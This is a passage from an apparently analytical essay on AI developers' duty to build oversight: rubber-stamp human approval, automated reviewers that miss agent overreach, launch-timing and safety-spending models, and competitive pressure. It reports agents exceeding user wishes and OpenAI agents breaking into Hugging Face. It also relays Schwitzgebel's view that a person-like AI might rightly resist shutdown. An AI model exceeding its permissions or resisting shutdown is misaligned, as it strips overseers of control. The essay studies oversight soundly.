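*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that the testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and 5 per cent after more than 50 requests.

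Anthropic has an interest in this result, since customers find an agent more convenient if it interrupts them less. The testers were also not risking their own files, and might have been more careful if they had been. Data from real use show a similar pattern. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found seriously harmful actions that the user had not clearly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. But users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

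People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. In the same report, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3 per cent of single requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger, but they must at least have read the plans.

Experienced users oversee Claude Code differently from new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, found that new users let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They had shifted from approving each step towards monitoring the work and intervening. The figures do not show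 how many of these interruptions prevented harm.

### Feeling responsible without having control

A developer can also reduce an overseer's mistakes by removing bad options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. A simulated AI system left different groups with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, blocking the rest as unsafe. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

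People with only one available action chose better than everyone else, because they had few ways to choose wrongly. Those with two actions did no better than those with six. People with one action also felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, which all felt about equally responsible.

The support therefore improved safety only when it left the person no meaningful choice, and at that point the person was hardly overseeing anything. A person with only one button to press cannot answer for the result, and if safety is the only aim, the designer might as well let the system act.

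The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. They answered just after a crash that none of them could have prevented, yet those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. An organisation could exploit this by giving its overseers options that make no difference, so that they blame themselves when something goes wrong.

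### The case against nominal oversight

Ben Green made the best-known criticism of oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, many of which let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions as long as a person oversees the algorithm. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement then makes a bad system look acceptable. A legislature that would never let a computer refuse benefits on its own may accept the system once an official has to approve each refusal, even if she approves nearly all of them. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the developer can blame her.

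Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise argue that oversight in name only makes harmful systems seem legitimate and shifts blame to users. The case of the safety driver in Tempe is a partial example.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. Walter (2023) similarly argues that organisations should rely on human monitors only for uses in which they have proved that the monitors prevent harm.

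Human oversight sometimes works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate. A computer gave each family a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could also read the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score.

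The Dutch official who saw only a warning label had no such evidence, and the testers at Anthropic had it but, after 50 harmless requests, saw little reason to use it. Green's criticism is therefore right about rules that merely require an official to be present. It does not show that agencies should remove the official, because doing so would not fix a bad system and would give the people it assesses one less chance to be heard.

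### If people cannot oversee the system

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. An official who has ten seconds to review each refusal has no duty to find every error. A developer might go further and argue that it has no duty to make oversight possible if no official could oversee its agent effectively.

The principle excuses the official but not the developer, who can always meet its duty of precaution by not releasing the agent. Similarly, a driver whose brakes are beyond repair cannot be obliged to brake, but she can be obliged to leave the car at home. The reason the oversight fails determines what the developer has to do instead.

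Human oversight often fails because the job isn't designed for people. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the system's typical mistakes and concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was, see how the system had reached its results, contribute something that mattered and discuss their work with other overseers.

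In such cases, the developer's duty is to design for the overseer's needs. Sterz and colleagues describe one promising method, in which a system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people are more accurate when they choose from such a set. A developer could also have the official form her own view before she sees the agent's, although people like systems that work this way less.

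Sometimes no design can make human oversight effective, because the system works too fast or assesses things that people cannot see. The developer should then stop presenting human review as protection and must rely on other precautions. If none is good enough, the developer must withhold the system unless waiting would lead to more deaths than releasing it.

A developer needs a test to tell which of these cases it is in. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary luggage. A housing office could likewise add invented wrongful refusals to the official's queue and count how many she catches. If she caught 60 out of 100, the office could be fairly confident that her true rate was between 50 and 70 per cent. The developer would have to build a way to add the test cases without sending letters to real tenants. An article in The Parliament Magazine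 argues that European law should make such tests compulsory. The tests work best for errors of fact, such as a misread pay slip, because the office has to know that a refusal is wrong before it can plant it.

### Using AI to oversee AI

Developers can reply that people don't have to oversee an agent without help. Anthropic's automatic reviewer performed as well after 50 requests as at the start. An AI system can also read every record and pass the few worrying ones to a person, who can give each one proper attention.

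But automatic reviewers make mistakes too. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user knows what she agreed to, so the agent could ask her at that point. This would be a better use of her attention than answering 50 routine requests, and it fits the evidence that people and AI do better when they divide the work.

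The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous mistake in every 100 tasks, and its reviewer generally misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, one task in 1,000 goes wrong. But if the reviewer misses half of this agent's mistakes because they share blind spots, the rate is one in 200. A developer therefore has to test the reviewer on the agent's real mistakes, not only on invented ones.

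Anthropic says that automatic review is no replacement for careful human review where a mistake could damage important infrastructure. Its experiment suggests that few people review carefully when requests keep coming. A company that relies on careful review has to limit the number of requests, allow enough time for each, and use reviewers who understand what the command would do.

Someone also has to decide what the automatic reviewer blocks, study what it misses, and answer to the tenant if it lets a wrongful refusal through.

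## What society gains from safer design and what it costs

Developers have to pay people to study an automatic reviewer's mistakes, and careful testing can postpone a release by months. The argument's fifth premise is that the money and time spent on oversight and review are proportionate to the risk, so testing that premise requires an estimate of what society gains in return. Safer design could prevent harm, help people correct errors sooner, give them good reason to trust a system and use it more widely, and leave them free to change course later. Of these benefits, researchers have measured the prevention of harm best, though seldom in a way that shows how much oversight contributed.

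### Less harm

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes some of the best data. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven about 220 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94 per cent, or about three crashes instead of 50. The count includes crashes that other people caused. Waymo's cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag. They now cover more than four million miles a week, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that they prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

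Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths, which are rare. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. Results for a single city can also mislead. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where average human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, but those drivers would still have had a 30 per cent chance of having none.

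Waymo compares its whole system with human drivers, so its data don't isolate the effect of oversight. Nobody sits behind the wheel to take over, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to do in Tempe. The results suggest that a well-designed car can be very safe without a live supervisor on board. Waymo also puts its system through a safety review, which may have contributed to these results. Comparing reviewed cars with unreviewed ones on public roads would be reckless, but the company could publish the faults its review caught and simulate the crashes they would have caused.

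### Errors corrected sooner

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Fuzzing can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components used to build other software. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says Claude found hundreds of bugs and wrote about 180 million lines of proofs.

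No human reviewer could read that much, so a small program checks each step instead, and it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest or careful. Kleppmann (2025) had expected this in *Prediction*, writing that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI must then try again.

Claude's no-crash proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that a program will not crash or misuse memory under those conditions, but not that it does what its users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about AI-written proofs in general in *The proof is in the spec*. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding exactly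 what to prove.

Nobody has a mathematical definition of "regular pay" that fits every pay slip, so a proof would not have caught the housing agent's misreading of the tenant's bonus. Proofs are better suited to the ordinary software around the agent. A developer might prove that no refusal goes out without a logged approval, or that the stop command always cancels the agent's passwords.

In Anthropic's project, an AI reviewed conventional code, so the result is weak evidence of how well people can oversee an AI agent. It does show that one kind of review has become much cheaper. Because the duty to take precautions depends on what they cost, developers may now be obliged to run checks that would have been unreasonable to demand a few years ago.

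### Trust that allows wider use

Hospitals and other high-stakes organisations have been slow to adopt modern AI, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* names safety as a major reason. Its example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An independent trial before the rollout could have protected patients from the tool's failures, and the same kind of trial could have helped persuade doctors to use a better one.

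Safety doesn't guarantee trust, however. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. People also trust systems that don't deserve it, as the hospitals did. Society benefits when people's trust in a system matches its performance, but there is little evidence that oversight produces such trust. Published crash data at least let a city council check a company's claims before granting a permit.

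### Choices kept open

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Being able to reverse course can therefore be a reason to adopt such a technology sooner.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to use an AI agent for five years. There is an 80 per cent chance that the agent will save $1 million a year and a 20 per cent chance that it will do $6 million of damage a year. If the city could not stop using it, the expected loss of $6 million would exceed the expected gain of $4 million, so the city should refuse. If logs and a stop control allowed the city to detect the damage and stop after one year, the expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, and the city would come out $2.8 million ahead on average.

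The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence of how often organisations use such an option. OpenAI used one when it restored the earlier GPT-4o within about a day. A housing office that has dismissed the officials who decided applications may be unable to stop using the system, whatever controls the developer supplied.

### The claim that delay kills

The time that safer design takes may matter more than the money. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that people kept from existing could have prevented them. His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

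Andreessen is right that people who die waiting for a cure matter as much as people killed by a machine. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. But "murder" is the wrong word for holding back a product to test it. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a developer that kills people through a careless release is harder to defend. His claim about "any" slowing is also too broad, since a few more days of testing for the flattering GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have led to any deaths.

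Delaying an AI system's release leads to more deaths only if patients would otherwise have benefited sooner. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding the next one a month later may not delay anyone's treatment, and faster trials would save more lives than an earlier release. Andreessen's worry about delay is much stronger where a system could start saving people on the day of its release.

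Driverless cars come closer to that case. In "The Enemy of Good" (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths if companies could sell driverless cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. They varied their assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10 per cent rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years. Over 30 years it did so in every condition they tried, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

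Autonomous cars would save few lives at first. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a 2016 speech that gave the previous year's American road deaths as about 35,200. If cars that are 10 per cent safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 350 of those deaths a year. The large estimates of lives saved depend on the cars becoming more common and improving over decades.

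The cars can improve only if their makers learn from mistakes, which takes records, investigation and a way to install repairs. Regulators also have to know that a car is 10 per cent safer before they let companies sell it. So the RAND model supports a lower standard at release, combined with careful review afterwards. But it concerns crashes that each hurt a few people, and a system that could harm millions at once might leave no chance to improve it.

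Waymo's 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes exceeds RAND's strictest threshold, although Waymo's figure covers mapped city roads and RAND counted deaths. A city that bans such cars until they are perfect should explain why its residents ought to accept the extra injuries.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Such a patient may rationally choose an operation that could kill her, because she will die without it.

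In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it ends ageing and they live another 1,400 years, roughly what they could expect if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people already have. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

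Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. These are some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he adjusts for people's preference for earlier benefits.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
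| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

These waits come from weighing the risk of dying before the launch against the risk that the launch fails. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of failing, she would have gained the long life in only 80 per cent of cases, so waiting a year lowers her chance of it by about 2 percentage points. A year of research that cuts the 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises her chance by the same amount. The two effects nearly balance, and the best wait is only eight months.

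The rule permits launching at very high risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is still about 19 per cent after 9.4 years, yet launching is then the better choice under the model.

A patient chooses surgery for herself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would choose for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. A one in five chance of death is far greater than the everyday risks, such as traffic, that society has to allow without everyone's consent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. That is a reason to count their interests heavily, but it doesn't entitle a company to impose the gamble on everyone else.

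The model also leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if humanity died out. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend this exclusion as the correct view. When a critic said that society should not base decisions on it, he replied that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group.

Bostrom's more detailed models strongly support oversight and review. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and use the results to decide whether to launch it. A single simulated test barely distinguishes a system with a 20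 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, which passes 80 per cent of the time, from one with a 10 per cent chance, which passes 90 per cent of the time. Testing still improves the expected outcome, provided that whoever controls the launch will act on a failure.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would help. A badly designed rule might also produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. A developer that delays a release should therefore be able to name the work it will do in the extra time.

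### How much safety is worth buying

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less likely to kill everyone. In his main example, there is a 1 per cent risk that this happens in ten years' time. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

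Jones finds that, on those assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk to about 0.67 per cent. This estimate ignores future generations. If people also gave modest weight to one future generation as large as today's population, the recommended spending would rise to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

Nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so Jones ran it ten million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent and his other main assumptions are unchanged. The case for spending therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk, which Jones had to assume.

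Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting distant generations. These estimates concern whole societies, so a particular developer cannot work out from them how many reviewers to hire. Jones also points out that AI companies impose large costs on other people. A company that compared the price of a safeguard only with its own likely losses would buy too little safety.

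Jones criticizes haste, but in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, he found that large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. Houlden extends that analysis to allow the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the result because people then give up less by avoiding the risk.

Spending on safety can also reduce the delay that worries Bostrom. In his model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 3.9. The risk at launch also falls, from about 19 per cent to about 3 per cent. A developer worried about deaths from delay therefore has a strong reason to pay for more safety research now.

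### Finding the break-even point

Suppose a developer has built an agent that designs treatments for individual patients. Hospitals are ready to use it, and it would save 2,000 lives a month from the day of its release. The same skills could help someone make a weapon that kills ten million people. If the developer releases the agent today, the chance of this is 0.3 per cent. Each month of work on monitoring and access controls would remove 30 per cent of the remaining risk.

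| Month of delay | Risk at the start | Risk removed | Expected deaths prevented | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300% | 0.090% | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.210% | 0.063% | 6,300 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.147% | 0.044% | 4,410 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.103% | 0.031% | 3,087 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.072% | 0.022% | 2,161 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 0.050% | 0.015% | 1,513 | 2,000 |

A month's delay prevents as many deaths as it causes when it removes 0.02 per cent of risk, since 0.02 per cent of ten million is 2,000. The developer should wait five months and then release the agent, because a sixth month would cause about 500 more deaths than it prevented. A cautious developer might justify a six-month delay by citing its totals, about 26,500 deaths prevented and 12,000 caused, but those totals include the benefits of the first five months.

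The answer depends heavily on the first estimate of the risk. If the starting risk were below about one in 1,500, even the first month of delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The developer can measure the benefits in hospital trials, but it cannot measure a risk like that. If the weapon could kill all eight billion people, a month's delay would save as many lives as it lost by removing a risk of one in four million, and somebody could use that figure to defend almost any delay. Outside reviewers should therefore examine both the estimate of the risk and the evidence that the planned work would reduce it.

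The developer could also try to release part of the benefit early. Suppose it could immediately give hospitals a version that cannot design anything dangerous and saves 1,500 lives a month. Holding back the full agent would then lead to only 500 avoidable deaths a month, and the developer could justify nine months of work instead of five.

For the housing agent, the calculation is much simpler, because a delay only takes some staff time and slows decisions for some tenants. Most oversight imposes burdens like these, along with some loss of privacy, and the developer can use the Hand formula to compare them with the harm that oversight prevents.

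### Resilience as an alternative

Society can also protect itself by becoming better at withstanding misuse and accidents. Kapoor and colleagues call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on each developer to make its model safe. They recently founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on resilience among other things.

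*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such measures into those that avoid harmful uses, those that defend against them and those that remedy the damage. If criminals might use AI to attack a hospital's computers, the government could make it harder for them to obtain the tools. The hospital could repair weak software, perhaps with proofs like Anthropic's, and keep backups and paper forms so that it could treat patients during an attack. These measures work whichever model the criminals use, including one that a careless developer has released for anyone to download. Hugging Face also relied on its own defences when it contained the OpenAI agents.

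Strong defences elsewhere in society reduce what developers owe, because a developer's safeguard is worth less when others would stop the harm anyway. But these defences also shift costs to the people at risk. A hospital pays for its own backups while the developer earns the revenue, and a small clinic may be unable to afford them. A tenant who loses her rent support and then her home has no equivalent backup. Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to organise a recovery. Resilience works best if developers help pay for it and warn potential victims early about what their systems can do.

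### A possible cost to the systems themselves

Safeguards might also harm AI systems, if those systems matter morally for their own sake. In "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that developers confine, watch, alter and shut down AI systems, and deceive them in tests. Doing these things to a person would raise serious moral questions. The philosophers find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both.

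Eric Schwitzgebel objects to the aim of making such systems safe if they are persons. A person with proper self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first and resist serious oppression, so designing her to be perfectly obedient would deny her that self-respect. Making her enjoy serving would not help. Schwitzgebel compares a world of cheerful, servile AI persons to one with a master race and a race of willing slaves. On this view, Microsoft's draft rule that a model must never resist shutdown would be deeply wrong if the model were a person.

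Nobody knows whether any current model has interests. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was highly uncertain about the moral status of its models, and let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued the same year that there was no evidence of consciousness in existing systems, and called work on their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He feared that people would believe that machines that only imitate suffering really suffer, and would campaign for their rights. He wants developers to avoid building systems that seem conscious. Schwitzgebel partly agrees, and has argued that an AI system's design should not mislead people about its moral status.

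If an AI system has interests, some of the oversight mechanisms that developers are obliged to build could harm it more than others. Recording its actions does it little harm and may reveal signs of distress. Stopping it need not be like killing it if the developer keeps its weights and can restart it, and the old version is also useful to investigators. Retraining is more troubling because it might change what the system cares about. Schwitzgebel's objection applies most directly to training a model to welcome its own subordination. It has less force against a stop control that works from outside the model, which does not require the model to want to be stopped.

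Even a person with full rights may have to accept quarantine if she could infect others, so moral status would not exempt a dangerous system from all control. It would require the developer to use the least harmful control that works. A developer that came to believe its system was probably a person should stop making and selling copies of it. If the developer removed the stop control instead, other people would be left at risk and the system would still be working for its owner.

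## Whether the duty holds when competitors or customers reject safeguards

If a developer stops selling a system, a rival may sell a similar one a month later. Developers can therefore excuse skipping safeguards by arguing that if a careful company holds back, a careless one will take its place. If this excuse is valid, the argument's sixth premise is false, because other people's conduct can cancel the duty.

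The milder version of the excuse is that restraint changes nothing, because the same people get hurt either way. A bolder version holds that restraint makes matters worse, because the careful company loses customers, researchers and influence to a company that cares less. Both versions hold only if a rival is able and willing to step in soon with a system at least as dangerous.

Suppose the housing office refuses to buy the agent unless the developer removes the queue that holds doubtful refusals for an official to review. The agent wrongly refuses 40 tenants a year with the queue and 60 without it. A rival's agent wrongly refuses 90. The developer should find out whether the office is bluffing. If the office really would buy from the rival, removing the queue prevents 30 wrongful refusals a year, which is a good reason to remove it. The developer has no such reason to remove the log, because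 the office never objected to it.

The excuse that a competitor would create the same risk anyway is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. A criminal who wants help with a computer virus needs only one willing system, so a second adds little danger. But each careless company adds to the risk of accidents. If OpenAI had not hacked Hugging Face, no rival would have done so in its place. If two companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting their agents break into someone's computers, the chance of at least one break-in is 1.99 per cent.

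### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to build safeguards, without knowing what the other will choose. If both build them, each gets a payoff of 4. If neither does, each gets 2, perhaps because accidents drive customers away. If only one does, it gets 1, because it pays for safeguards and loses business to its rival. The table shows one company's payoffs in two versions of the game, which differ only in what a company gets if it skips safeguards while its rival builds them.

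| The company's choice | Rival builds safeguards | Rival builds none |
|---|---|---|
| Builds safeguards (either game) | 4 | 1 |
| Builds none, if carelessness pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Builds none, if carelessness pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

If a company gets 3 by being careless when its rival is careful, mutual care is stable, because it would get 4 by being careful too. Mutual neglect is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to be careless gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by being careful. A company does better on average by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. It may therefore be enough to assure each company that the other is being careful, since neither has a reason to cheat if inspectors publish what each has built.

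If a careless company gets 5 when its rival is careful, neglect is better by exactly 1 whatever the rival does. Both companies end up with 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the labs' position. Assurances don't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by cheating. A law could solve it by fining neglect more than 1, which would make care the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 2.

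Inspection without fines can also work if the companies compete over many releases. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 on every later release if its rival responds by giving up safeguards too. The prospect of that loss won't deter a company that expects one release to put it permanently ahead.

The game includes payoffs only for the companies, not for tenants or Hugging Face. It explains why a company is tempted to neglect safeguards, but it doesn't show that the company is justified in exposing other people to the results. The business a company loses by being careful is a cost to weigh against the risk, like the cost of any other precaution.

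### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 paper with that title. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. On the second, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that even a tiny contribution to a harm counts as a fraction of that harm. A developer can't excuse a small increase in risk because nobody would notice it.

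A developer that expects a rival to replace it may prevent no harm by holding back, unlike the bandit in Glover's thought experiment, who saves the villagers 100 beans by staying at home. When someone else would do the harm anyway, Glover thought the argument for refusing had to rest largely on side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that telling George he must obviously accept ignored his integrity, since it treated his deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation.

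Even if George should accept the job, the argument is a reason for him to work slowly rather than match the other man's zeal. Likewise, a developer can claim to do less harm than its replacement only while it is more careful, so if it drops its safeguards to keep up, it loses its best reason to continue competing.

Andreessen treated failing to save people as killing them when he called delaying AI a form of murder, and a developer makes a similar mistake if it treats a rival's harm as its own. A hired killer has no defence if his client had a second killer waiting. Similarly, a developer that releases a careless system wrongs the people it injures, even if a rival would have released one anyway. If the developer holds back, it has at most failed to stop its rival. Consequentialists reject this distinction, and many people who accept it would set it aside if enough lives were at stake. But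 a developer that appeals to this exception needs good evidence that competing will save those lives.

Philosophers also debate whether people must do more when others do less. Suppose two bystanders see two children drowning, and one bystander walks away. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others does not require anyone to sacrifice more because others shirk. Critics reply that the remaining bystander should plainly save both children if he easily can. The debate bears on whether a careful developer must pay for defences against its rivals' systems. It does not excuse the developer from safeguarding its own systems, because Murphy's limit applies to the duty to help people, not to the duty to avoid harming them.

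Thomas Hobbes's argument comes closer to excusing the developer. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that anyone who behaved modestly and kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But he held that the duty still binds people in conscience, and that they must seek peace as long as they have some hope of getting it.

If a safeguard would ruin a company unless its rivals adopted it too, the duty to build it may similarly become a duty to seek an agreement or a law. The company would then have to disclose what it dropped, keep every safeguard it can afford, accept inspection, support rules that would bind it as well, and restore the safeguard once its rivals follow, whereas if its duty had simply lapsed, it could drop the safeguard and say nothing. If it lobbies against such rules, it can't use competition as an excuse for dropping the safeguard. Fear of ruin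 also doesn't justify a release that is likely to kill people, since nobody may kill strangers to stay in business.

### What companies promise if their rivals are careless

OpenAI included a limited version of the excuse in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

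The condition about overall risk is a good one. Applied strictly, it would limit the clause mostly to misuse, where a second poorly safeguarded system adds little risk. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. A company could also stay slightly more careful than its least careful rival while both steadily became less careful.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. According to Time magazine, it now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both leads the AI race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

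OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival has released, while Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its own place in the race. In a close race, two companies with Anthropic's rule might both continue because neither thinks it is clearly ahead. The promise to match rivals is more useful because, where carelessness has a payoff of 3, one company that visibly improves its safeguards could lead the others to improve theirs.

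Both companies have also asked for the agreement that Hobbes's reasoning would require them to seek. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their statement, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). That summer the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published calls for regulation of the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

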